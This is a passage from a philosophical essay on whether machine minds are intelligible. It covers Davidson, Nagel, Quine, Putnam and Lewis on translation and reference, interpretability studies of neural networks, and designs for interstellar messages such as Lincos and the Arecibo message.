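The sixth relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski held that an adequate theory of truth for a language must produce, for every sentence $s$ in it, a statement of the form

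$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

where $p$ is a translation of $s$ into the language of the theory. Davidson thought this captured our best understanding of truth. If so, "largely true but not translatable" doesn't describe anything we can understand.

This is probably the weakest step, because it fits awkwardly with Davidson's method. His interpreter starts with truth and uses it to work out what sentences mean, so Davidson dropped Tarski's requirement that $p$ translate $s$. A defender could reply that the interpreter starts only with truth in her own language, and learns to apply the notion to foreign sentences as she interprets them. But that describes how she comes to recognise truths in a foreign language, and critics can reasonably ask why there couldn't be truths she never recognises.

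Davidson considers one clever way around the argument. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Small differences between languages might add up to one we could not translate. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. They might tell us so, but if what they told us made no sense as translation, we should start to doubt our understanding of Saturnian.

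Partial failures of translation are much easier to accept. One language may lack a word that another has, and we can say exactly what is missing because we understand the rest. But Davidson argues that no evidence could force us to attribute such a difference to concepts rather than beliefs. If a friend calls a passing ketch a "yawl", the friend has either an unusual concept or a false belief, and we choose whichever makes better sense of everything else. Translating more of a language lets us describe the remaining differences more clearly.

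If Davidson's argument is sound, a mind must be intelligible, at least if it has beliefs and a language. We would not first have to prove that shared constraints push machines towards human concepts, because anything we could correctly credit with a mind would already be mostly translatable. Davidson did not conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because he thought that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

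The argument is less reassuring than it seems for people who want to understand machines, though. Refusing to call an untranslatable system a mind would not make it intelligible. The system might still predict events, make what look like plans and act on them, and we would still want to know how.

### Nine-year-olds and chess problems

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued that reality may contain things that people could never conceive of. He asks us to imagine people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could never understand many truths, such as those of advanced mathematics, but those truths would still hold. Other beings might likewise understand truths that we never could. Nagel thought it "crazily self-important" to suppose that our capacity for thought limits what the universe contains, and he accused Davidson of supposing it. On Nagel's view, Davidson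 confused what exists with what we could recognise.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, defends Davidson with an example from chess. A player resigns because the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. A child who knows the rules asks why, but can't follow the explanation, even when the players demonstrate it on the board. Tests show that the child will never be able to follow explanations this complicated. Yet the child already has every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and checkmate.

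The example shows that a language can express truths that some of its speakers will never grasp. Davidson can therefore agree with Nagel that there may be truths beyond us, as long as a translation of them into our language exists. Edward adds that Nagel never answers Davidson's argument from Tarski.

This is a good defence of Davidson, but it gives up much of what made his argument attractive to anyone hoping to understand machines. Even if everything a machine thinks has an English translation, there may be some translations that no person could find or understand.

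Timothy Williamson made a similar objection by imagining superintelligent Martians whose language is largely beyond human understanding. He concluded that theses like Davidson's tie truth to human abilities. *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski 2006) defends Davidson's view that all languages are translatable. Edward's distinction would help here too, since a sentence could be translatable into English even if no English speaker could understand it.

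Understanding in Nagel's example is also asymmetric, since adults understand nearly everything nine-year-olds say but the reverse is not true. Davidson says early in his paper that he will neglect such asymmetries. In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Hernández Iglesias makes the related objection that universal translatability is incompatible with accounts of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. An early stage of a language may be too rudimentary to express what speakers can say later. Hernández Iglesias wants to improve Davidson's case against conceptual relativism rather than defend relativism.

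Similarly, a machine that learned from human writing might be able to translate everything we say into its own terms, while we could translate only part of what it represents. Davidson would presumably reply that the part we could translate would let us recognise the machine as a mind and describe the gaps in our translation. That is plausible, but it puts no limit on how large or important those gaps might be.

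### Lions and ticks

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that "if a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." The remark reflects the idea that understanding a language requires at least partly sharing its speakers' way of life. A Davidsonian can ask what would make us think the lion was talking. If its sounds varied with the presence of prey, rivals or danger, we could begin to interpret them. If we found no such pattern after long study, we would have little reason to call the sounds a language.

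The biologist Jakob von Uexküll thought that each kind of animal lives in its own perceptual world, made up of the few things that matter to it. In his best-known example, a tick waits for the smell of butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then responds to warmth and the feel of hair and skin. This world is very different from ours, but Uexküll could easily describe it in ordinary language. Like Whorf's account of Hopi, the description undermines the claim that the two worlds have nothing in common.

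The tick is an easy case because its signals are few and we can measure them. A creature with thousands of senses that we lack would be much harder to interpret. We might need instruments to find out what it was reacting to, and until then it would be difficult to triangulate with it. These practical difficulties don't show that interpretation is impossible in principle.

Ellis raises a more basic problem. Davidson draws conclusions about what belief is from what an interpreter would have to assume. That makes sense only if beliefs are by nature the kind of thing an interpreter could discover. Many philosophers reject this and hold that beliefs are inner states that a person has or lacks, whether or not anyone could tell. Ellis finds little support for the assumption in Davidson's work, and the support he does find also depends on interpretation. In 1973, Davidson wrote that all understanding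 of another person's speech involves radical interpretation, but he later gave up that claim. Without it, it is harder to see why an imaginary linguist's methods should reveal what a mind is.

### Looking inside

Davidson's interpreter can observe only behaviour and its surroundings. In his 1974 reply to Davidson, the philosopher David Lewis instead imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how we could work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version for machines that starts from a network's weights, activations, history and relevant surroundings.

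Internal evidence can correct a charitable reading of behaviour. When Leela misses a win, an interpreter who sees only its moves will probably conclude that it never found one. But in some puzzles, Leela's last layers overrode a solution it had already reached, and behaviour alone would not distinguish these cases from those in which it never found a solution.

Chalmers wants to find a system's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards propositions such as "it is hot outside". Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active in a machine, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know the system's attitude towards the proposition, since it matters a great deal whether the system believes that a war has started or aims to start one.

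He challenges researchers to build a thought logger, a program that would record a system's most important attitudes as they change. A simple log for a chess program might include the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 gives an 80% chance of winning, the resulting goal of moving it there, and the move itself.

Chalmers draws on two ideas from the philosophy of mind to decide what a state represents. One is to consider what causes the state. If a unit in a network reliably responds to cats, this suggests it represents cats. The other is to consider how the system uses the state. If boosting the unit makes the network talk about cats, that is evidence too. Chalmers thinks that causes work best for perception and uses work better for abstract concepts like democracy, but that neither is likely to be enough alone.

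Existing methods provide parts of a thought logger. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located activity that seemed to encode the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. After they edited the model to put the tower in Rome, its advice for visiting the tower was also to fly to Rome. But questions about a tower in Rome didn't bring up the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had not changed a belief in the full sense. In 2024, Feng and colleagues used separate probes to find names and countries in a model's activations and to match them, recovering propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." These methods work on something like belief, and Chalmers points out that it is much less clear how to extend them to goals.

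Chalmers thinks any system with beliefs and desires must at least tend to act in ways it believes will bring about what it desires, even if its psychology doesn't resemble ours. This is a much weaker requirement than Davidson's charity, because it allows a system to be wrong about almost everything as long as its actions make sense given its errors. Chalmers also avoids the question of whether machines have minds by extending "attitude" to cover anything that works as a goal or a model of the world. In this sense, even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

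Chalmers also allows that there may be propositions that no sentence in our language expresses, and suggests that a thought log might need new notation to record them. Davidson could respond that if people learned to use the notation, it would become part of our language. If people could record the propositions but never understand them, they would be in the position of Edward's child.

### Do language models live in a world of their own?

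Other philosophers have applied Davidson's approach more directly. Chalmers cites work by Goldstein and Levinstein, and by Lederman and Mahowald, on whether language models have beliefs and desires according to interpretivism, the view that whether you have a belief depends on how an interpreter would make sense of you. Chatbots present a difficulty that Quine's villagers did not, because Davidson's method starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and a chatbot will assert a claim when playing one character and deny it when playing another. The interpreter first has to decide whether any of these assertions express what the system itself accepts.

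Scholars also disagree about what a language model's words refer to. In 2024, M. Beatrice Fazi argued that language models produce real language because they combine scattered pieces of text into a coherent whole, much as Kant thought the mind unifies experience. But she thinks that because they have no senses, they build a world of their own that refers to nothing outside it. A model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", for instance, but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

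In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson agrees that the language is real but uses Davidson to reject the idea of a separate world. We can tell that a chatbot has invented a fact only because we understand most of what it writes to be about the things we talk about. If its words were only about a separate world, they could not be false about ours. Denson suggests that a model trained on enough writing from the Mediterranean might link the sea with childhood memories about as well as most speakers do.

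According to Denson, a language model is connected to our world through the people who wrote its training text. They saw the sea and the rabbits, and their beliefs shaped the model's output as a whole, even though nobody can trace a particular sentence to a particular belief. People act, in effect, as the model's senses. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that language models are intelligible because of their human data, so it gives us no reason to expect that a machine that learned without human text would be intelligible too.

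We also learn little from Davidson's argument about what happens inside a language model. Denson argues that we can't translate between a model's vectors and our words, because the vectors are no more a language than the electrical activity of a brain is. If so, Davidson's argument can at best guarantee that we will understand most of what a language model writes. The computation that produces the writing could still be hard for us to follow.

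## Is there only one correct translation of a mind?

Even if we could interpret every mind, we might be able to interpret each one in several incompatible ways. The argument that a shared world makes a machine intelligible works only if the evidence determines a single translation. Quine thought it never does, even when two people are looking at the same rabbit.

### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

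Quine's linguist took the villager's "Gavagai" to mean "Lo, a rabbit". A second linguist might suspect that the villagers think in terms of parts rather than whole animals, and choose "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". A third might choose "Lo, a rabbit stage", where a stage is a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees some of its parts and one of its stages, so the villager's answers fit all three translations equally well, and pointing at the rabbit doesn't help the linguists choose between them.

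The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" An ear and a foot are different parts, so a yes seems to show that the word means the whole animal. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine answers that the linguist has assumed a translation of "is the same as". If the villager's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits rabbit parts too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection, while Christopher Hookway argued that a linguist can always keep the "rabbit parts" reading by adjusting the rest of the translation.

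So far this might only be a lack of evidence. Nobody knows how many rabbits lived in a particular valley in 1850, but there was a definite number. Quine made the stronger claim that there is no fact about which translation is right, so even a perfect observer would have nothing to discover.

Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. He argued that even if we chose one theory of nature and treated all its claims as settled, including those about the villager, the rival translations would still fit, and no further fact would make one of them right.

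This reply depends on the premises that physical facts settle any real facts about meaning and that they don't settle which translation is right. The second premise is easier to doubt, because Quine's case for it rests only on what speakers would accept or reject. Someone who thinks the villager's brain is relevant can reasonably say that Quine left out some of the evidence.

Davidson accepted that rival interpretations exist but thought them harmless. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. In one of his examples, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome. If the interpreter also takes "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true.

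### Shuffling three objects

Hilary Putnam showed that the same trick works for any language. Imagine a world that contains only a cat, a cherry and a stone, and a language with three predicates and a name for each object. We shuffle what the words refer to, replacing the cat with the cherry, the cherry with the stone, and the stone with the cat.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
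|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | the cat | the cherry |
| "Ruby" | the cherry | the stone |
| "Rocky" | the stone | the cat |
| "is a cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "is red" | the cherry | the stone |
| "is heavier than" | stone over cat, stone over cherry, cat over cherry | cat over cherry, cat over stone, cherry over stone |

"Nana is a cat" is true on the usual interpretation because "Nana" refers to the cat and "is a cat" applies to it. The sentence is also true on the shuffled interpretation, where "Nana" refers to the cherry and "is a cat" applies to the cherry. "Rocky is heavier than Nana" remains true because "Rocky" now refers to the cat, and the new list for "is heavier than" includes the cat over the cherry. "Ruby is a cat" remains false because "Ruby" now refers to the stone, and "is a cat" doesn't apply to the stone.

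The trick works because the names and predicates move together. If $I$ is the usual interpretation and $\pi$ is the shuffle, then for any name $a$ and predicate $F$,

$$I(a)\in I(F)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \pi(I(a))\in \pi(I(F))$$

Words like "not", "and" and "every" build longer sentences out of these simple ones, so the longer sentences keep their truth values too. There are five alternative interpretations with three named objects and 3,628,799 with ten.

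Listening to the speaker in other situations would not help either. We can take "is a cat" to mean "is the object that the shuffle puts in a cat's place", and the sentences will then be true in the same circumstances as before. So even a complete account of when every sentence is true would not determine what the words refer to.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, rejected the natural objection that "Nana" refers to the cat because the cat, and not the cherry, causes us to say it. He argued that "causes" is another word, which we can reinterpret along with the rest. He wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does", because a theory of how words connect to things is just more theory.

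Lewis argues in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this answer confuses a constraint with a description of it. If causes fix reference, then a correct interpretation has to link words to the things that actually cause their use, not just make the sentence "causes fix reference" come out true. In the same way, a fence keeps sheep in a field whatever the word "fence" refers to. This seems right, but it shows only that something could fix reference, not what does.

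### Natural properties

Lewis had first tried to limit the interpretations in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his six constraints, including Davidson's principle of charity and a requirement to treat the speaker as a rational person who says what they believe. Lewis thought the constraints would exclude radically different interpretations, but he still saw no objective way to choose between rabbits and rabbit stages.

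In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983), Lewis answered Putnam by adding a constraint on what words refer to. Some ways of grouping things follow real similarities, but most don't. Electrons form a natural group, for example, while the coffee in Lewis's cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe do not. Lewis held that a correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making the speaker's theory true and assigning natural referents to their words.

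In his view, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less natural because defining them in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions, but an arbitrary collection of objects would need a far longer chain.

This constraint rules out very little in the world of three objects. The shuffled relation puts the cat before the cherry and the cherry before the stone, which is roughly their order from softest to hardest, and the constraint allows an ordering by softness. In a world with millions of cats, a shuffle would usually make "cat" refer to a jumble of unrelated things, so Lewis could reject it.

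But naturalness doesn't clearly solve Quine's original problem. The encyclopedia presents "rabbit" as more eligible than "undetached rabbit part", but in a footnote to *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis says that rabbit parts and stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He was willing to accept moderate indeterminacy as long as "rabbit" could not mean just anything.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows why we need some preference of this kind. "Grue" applies to green things until some future time $t$ and to blue things after it, and "bleen" is defined the other way round. Someone who has called every emerald "green" until now could have meant grue all along, and nothing they have said so far would reveal the difference.

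Learning from experience has the same problem. Every emerald examined so far was both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds after $t$. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find green the complicated property, since they would define it as grue until $t$ and bleen afterwards. So we can't reject "grue" just because our definition of it mentions a time.

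Simplicity therefore can't settle the matter until we choose a vocabulary. Lewis makes the same point about scientific laws. For any theory, however complicated, we can invent a predicate $F$ that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. The whole theory can then be stated as the single axiom "everything is $F$". Lewis avoids this result by requiring the basic vocabulary to name only perfectly natural properties.

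In Lewis's account, a machine doesn't strictly have to share our preference for green, because naturalness belongs to properties and not to whoever thinks about them. But Lewis also considers how well an interpretation fits behaviour. If a network would start sorting emeralds with sapphires at time $t$, "grue" would fit its behaviour better than "green", and Lewis accepts that words can refer to grue. To know which one a network represents, we need to know how it would treat cases that its training never covered.

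The best evidence that a network has learned green, rather than some grue-like property, is that it keeps recognising green things in unfamiliar settings, where some grue-like rules would have failed. The conjecture that deep networks favour simple solutions offers less support, because what counts as simple again depends on the vocabulary. Adversarial examples are a reason for doubt, since most people would find the patterns behind them bizarre things to track.

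It also matters whose standard of naturalness we use. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* lists "parochial eligibility", which depends on the interpreter's point of view, among the alternatives to Lewis's version. If eligibility is parochial, we can't infer from our preference for green what another kind of mind prefers. If it is objective, as Lewis thought, machines and people share a standard, but a machine with a better grasp of physics might meet it more fully than we do.

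### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

Unlike the linguist, who could not look inside the villager's head, researchers can inspect every number in a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this access is enough to find a single explanation.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. You can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. You can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or you can check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either case. To explain the network, you have to identify which method it uses and which units carry out each step.

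Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the job by itself, and then work out what each of its units computes. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

The other way starts with a method and looks for units whose activity matches its steps. Changing those units must also have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. Méloux and colleagues tried only two methods, but both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

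The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The counts probably exaggerate the ambiguity. A circuit qualifies if it works after everything else has been removed, and a network with spare capacity may contain several parts that could each do the job, even if it normally uses only one. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and justify anything it leaves out, but they don't show that only one explanation would meet it.

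None of the tested restrictions removed the ambiguity. Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the improvement levelled off after four operations. That is mildly encouraging for large models, which have to do many things with the same units.

### When the map does the work

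Researchers who search for matching units assume that each step of a method has its own units. But a step may be spread across a whole layer, so they first apply a mathematical map that rearranges the layer's activations, then look for the steps in the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when there is no limit on how complicated this map can be.

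They proved that under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's next step, and set activations that make the network give the matching answer. Because the map itself contains the algorithm, the network needs to contribute very little.

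Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task at all. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm registers the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to pick a name. To test whether a network used this algorithm, the researchers replaced the part of its activations that supposedly encoded the order with the same part from another sentence, and checked whether the answer changed as it would under the algorithm.

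With a complicated map, the test succeeded 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In one 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

We can block this result by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but can't compute much themselves. The success of these maps rose during training, roughly in step with the model's performance. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the restriction, and other researchers have found concepts that networks don't encode linearly. Linear maps may therefore miss part of what the network represents, but without the restriction we can find whatever we look for. Choosing linear maps over others resembles choosing green over grue, with linear directions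 in the role of natural properties.

A second safeguard is to test the map on new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. Like a hypothesis about grue, it fit the cases already seen but failed on the new ones. This failure is a good reason to distrust a map that hasn't passed such a test. It doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees that some map works for every name, whether or not anyone could learn it from examples.

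### Nearly the same answers

Two networks can also have different internal arrangements even though their behaviour is almost identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a large family of models that includes image classifiers and many language models. These models represent each input $x$ as a vector $f(x)$ and each possible answer $y$ as a vector $g(y)$, and they give an answer more probability when the two vectors have a larger dot product:

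$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their representations are the same apart from a linear transformation. The proof requires diversity, meaning the vectors spread out in every available dimension. Large language models easily meet this condition because they have many more possible answers than dimensions.

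Real models' outputs never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations. Suppose a classifier arranges its answer vectors around a circle, with the inputs for each answer clustered near it. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. Lengthening all the answer vectors makes both models more certain of the same answers, so their outputs become nearly identical. The clusters don't move, so the representations remain as different as before.

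In a simulation, the standard measure of difference between the two models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew. But the similarity of their representations stayed at about 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that a linear transformation converts one model's representations into the other's.

Something like this also happened when an image classifier was trained twice in the same way. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships after one run, and between cars and horses after the other. The two classifiers performed about equally well. This is a weaker case than the theorem describes, because their outputs were not nearly identical and the researchers had allowed them only two dimensions.

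A stricter comparison of outputs can remove the ambiguity. The standard measure largely ignores the relative probabilities of answers that are very unlikely under both models, such as "ship" and "chair" for a photo of a dog. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that includes these probabilities, and proved that when it is small enough, the models' representations must be similar. The trained image classifiers were too far apart by this measure for the guarantee to apply. In a simpler task, wider networks were closer together and had more similar representations, as expected under the convergence hypothesis.

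In this case the ambiguity came partly from a lack of evidence. The missing information was in the models' outputs, but the usual measure gave it almost no weight. More evidence would not resolve the ambiguity in Sutter's theorem in the same way, because the competing maps can already use complete information about the network.

### Agreement is not content

Convergence between models would help with all of this if similar representations had to have the same content. But Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity can't settle what either model represents.

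Fodor raised a problem for the idea that a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that seeing a dog puts you in a certain state, and that seeing a horse in bad light sometimes puts you in the same state. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in bad light", and you made no mistake when you saw the horse. We would like to say instead that the state represents dogs and that you mistook the horse for one.

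Two vision models might both respond to horses in bad light as they do to dogs. Both might represent dogs and misclassify the horses, or both might represent a single category that includes dogs and horses in bad light. Their similarity score would be equally high in either case, because it compares patterns of response, and those would be the same.

Landau and Keren see a practical example of this in the finding by Gröger and colleagues that much of the measured convergence disappears after correcting for chance. The example doesn't quite fit, because chance similarity is a statistical problem that the shuffling test corrects for, whereas Fodor's problem would remain even if the corrected score were 1.

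Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state is for. In the theories they favour, a state represents dogs if the system has come to use it for dealing with dogs, so responding to a horse is a failure. Some versions tie this purpose to biological evolution, which would exclude machines. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows purposes that come from learning or design. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to study how the rest of a network uses a state, as well as what activates it.

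This handles the horse well, since training would have penalised the mistake. It helps less with grue, because a state's purpose is only as precise as the tasks that shaped it. Before time $t$, a state that tracks green and one that tracks grue would have been equally useful, so we can't tell from a history of successful use which one training produced.

### Does looking inside help?

Access to a network's internals clearly removes some of the indeterminacy, as it did with the wins that Leela found and then overrode.

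Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that each network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which an explanatorily faithful account has to match. They are partly right, because the network does perform one particular series of calculations. But someone has to decide which activations match which step, and that decision raises the same problem as Sutter's maps and Méloux's thousands of readings. To that extent, looking inside the network moves the problem from the link between words and the world to the link between activations and our descriptions of them.

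The problem is probably smaller in its new place, because the network's own structure is a reason to prefer some descriptions. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can immediately use information that lies along a linear direction, but not information that takes eight more layers to decode. This supports using linear maps, whether or not people find them natural. The argument isn't decisive, since a deep network may have enough layers left to do the decoding.

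How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on whether the rival descriptions predict different observations. If "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" lead to the same predictions about a network in every situation and after every change to its weights, we can choose either, as we choose a temperature scale. The choice between "green" and "grue" matters, because one of them will eventually give a wrong prediction. Méloux and colleagues note that someone with practical aims could accept several explanations as long as each one lets them predict and control the network's behaviour. A safety researcher would need this to hold in situations the network has not yet encountered, and the tests run so far may not show which explanations will work there.

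## What have attempts to write messages for aliens shown?

Someone writing to another star system cannot watch the readers, point at things or ask questions, as Quine's linguist could with the villagers. A message and its reply would take more than eight years even for the nearest star, so the writer has to teach the language within the message itself, to a reader they will never meet. A small number of scientists and artists have worked on this problem since 1960, and some have tested their messages on human readers. Their work is the closest we have to an experiment on what two minds can communicate when they share only the universe they live in.

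### From pulses to conversation

In 1960, the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published one of the most ambitious designs, Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*. He based it on the symbolic logic of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. According to daviddarling.info, radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths would serve as speech sounds and combine into words.

Lincos starts with pulses, because four pulses don't just stand for the number four. They are four of something. The next lessons, which Umberto Eco describes in *Space Languages*, put unfamiliar signals between groups of pulses:

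$$\bullet\bullet\bullet < \bullet\bullet\bullet\bullet \qquad\quad \bullet\bullet\bullet\bullet + \bullet\bullet = \bullet\bullet\bullet\bullet\bullet\bullet$$

Nothing about the signal for "+" suggests addition, so the receiver has to work out its meaning from examples. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, presents the signals as sounds. After hearing "beep bloop beep tweet beep beep" and enough similar examples, a listener should realise that "bloop" means plus and "tweet" means equals. Freudenthal then replaces the pulses with binary numerals, so that four becomes 100 and five becomes 101, and moves on to the rest of arithmetic and to logic.

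Lincos teaches time by repeatedly pairing a signal of a fixed length with the same number, so that the receiver can work out how long a second is. A signal that lasts five seconds is an example of five seconds, just as five pulses are an example of five.

Behaviour is harder to convey, since a radio signal can't contain an example of a person. Freudenthal writes conversations instead. In one, a character asks another for the $x$ that makes $4x = 10$. The answer 10/4 gets the reply "Mal", and the answer 5/2 gets "Ben". These words mean "bad" and "good" rather than "false" and "true", because 10/4 is correct but not in its lowest terms. A receiver who saw nothing wrong with 10/4 might decide that "Ben" just ends a conversation, or that the first character likes small numbers. More examples would rule out some readings, but the receiver needs some idea of approval to think of the right one.

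Even the logic of Lincos may be less universal than it looks. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026) argues that intuitionism played a pivotal role in the language's design. Intuitionists regard mathematics as a mental construction and don't accept that every statement must be either true or false. Human mathematicians disagree about this, so alien mathematicians might too. The early lessons are safer, because intuitionists and classical mathematicians both accept that four and two make six.

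### A picture in 1,679 bits

In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a much shorter message towards a star cluster in the constellation Hercules. Its length, 1,679 bits, is the product of the primes 23 and 73, so the bits can be arranged in a rectangle in only two ways, apart from a single line. They look like noise in rows of 73, but in rows of 23 they form a picture that includes the numbers from 1 to 10, a double helix, a human figure and the solar system.

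A number has the same prime factors everywhere, but the receiver also has to think of arranging the digits in a rectangle and then recognize a small patch of ones as a picture of a body.

Frank Drake, who led the design of the message, had tried the idea on colleagues much earlier. As Heller (2017) recounts in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, Drake sent an early version in 1962 to the nine scientists who had attended a conference with him the year before. Only Bernard Oliver replied, with a string of bits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. Oliver had plainly worked out the format, though Heller thinks that even an educated person could hardly have interpreted the content of Drake's message. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had seen Drake's message in a magazine for amateur code-breakers did decode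 it.

Software may be able to find a message's format without human help. Science News describes an algorithm by Hector Zenil that automatically works out the dimensions of a message's picture, but not what the picture shows.

### Chemistry, physics and programs

A reader who has learned only arithmetic still has no words for things. In 1990, the mathematician Carl DeVito and the linguist Richard Oehrle proposed using chemistry to teach them, as Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley describe in a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015). The message would start with the chemical elements, the melting and boiling points of pure substances and the behaviour of gases. From these, the receiver could learn units such as the gram, the calorie and the kelvin before the two sides moved on to more interesting subjects.

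Another approach is to send programs. McConnell (2021) argues in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* that a sender would want to compress its data, and that compressed data looks random to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it. The sender could include a program that unpacks the data, and could teach the programming language with lines such as "1 ? 1 = 2" and "2 ? 1 = 3". The language needs few basic symbols. CosmicOS, a worked-out system by Paul Fitzpatrick, has four: 0, 1 and a pair of brackets.

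Programs would also let the receiver experiment without waiting years for an answer. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the thousand most significant objects in a solar system would take less than 100 kilobytes. But such a program contains nothing to identify its moving points as planets, and he warns that people might run an alien program without understanding how it works or what it is for. He sees the same problem in AI systems that learn from examples, because an outside observer can't tell how they will respond to different situations.

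All these designs assume that the receiver can detect the signal and recognise it as deliberate. Beyond that, they assume different things.

| Design | What the receiver must also have |
|---|---|
| Lincos | Counting, a sense of duration, a habit of generalising from examples, and something like conversation for the later lessons |
| Arecibo message | Prime factors, vision or a substitute for it, and a habit of seeing shapes on a grid as objects |
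| DeVito and Oehrle's language | A chemistry of elements and pure substances, and an interest in measuring them |
| Programs | Arithmetic, the idea of following rules step by step, and a machine to do it |

### Arrows, interests and Maya kings

The art historian Ernst Gombrich made the best-known objection to using pictures in messages for aliens. In 1972, NASA launched the Pioneer 10 spacecraft with a metal plaque that shows a man, a woman and the craft's route from Earth, marked with an arrow. In an essay that year, "The Visual Image", Gombrich pointed out that the arrowhead is a convention that would mean nothing to creatures that never had anything like a bow and arrow. They might also take the outlines of the two people for bent wire. We see bodies because we have looked at many line drawings and already know what bodies look like.

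Richard Saint-Gelais makes a broader version of this point in the NASA book. When he draws two triangles on a blackboard, one pointing left and the other right, his students don't know what they mean. Once he tells them to imagine the triangles in a lift, they recognise the symbol for opening the doors. Readers always rely on a setting like this to interpret a sign, so anyone writing an interstellar message has to include the setting in the message, and the reader will need to interpret that too.

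Supporters of messages based on science usually answer that physics is the same everywhere. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, accepts that there is one world but argues that science depends on the bodies, society and culture of those who study it as well as on nature. He concludes that we must presume alien science to be out of our reach. *Xenology* gives a milder example, in which people might have found the laws of heat and diffusion before those of motion and gravity if Newton had started from geology rather than astronomy. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, wonder whether even a technologically advanced species has to do physics at all.

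The neural networks that learned to predict orbits support part of Rescher's case, since the length of their memory determined whether they found Newton's concepts or Kepler's. But they don't support his conclusion, because people understand both sets of concepts and can convert one into the other. A species with radio must also have learned to control wavelengths in some way, which would give us something in common to start from, even if it thinks about them very differently.

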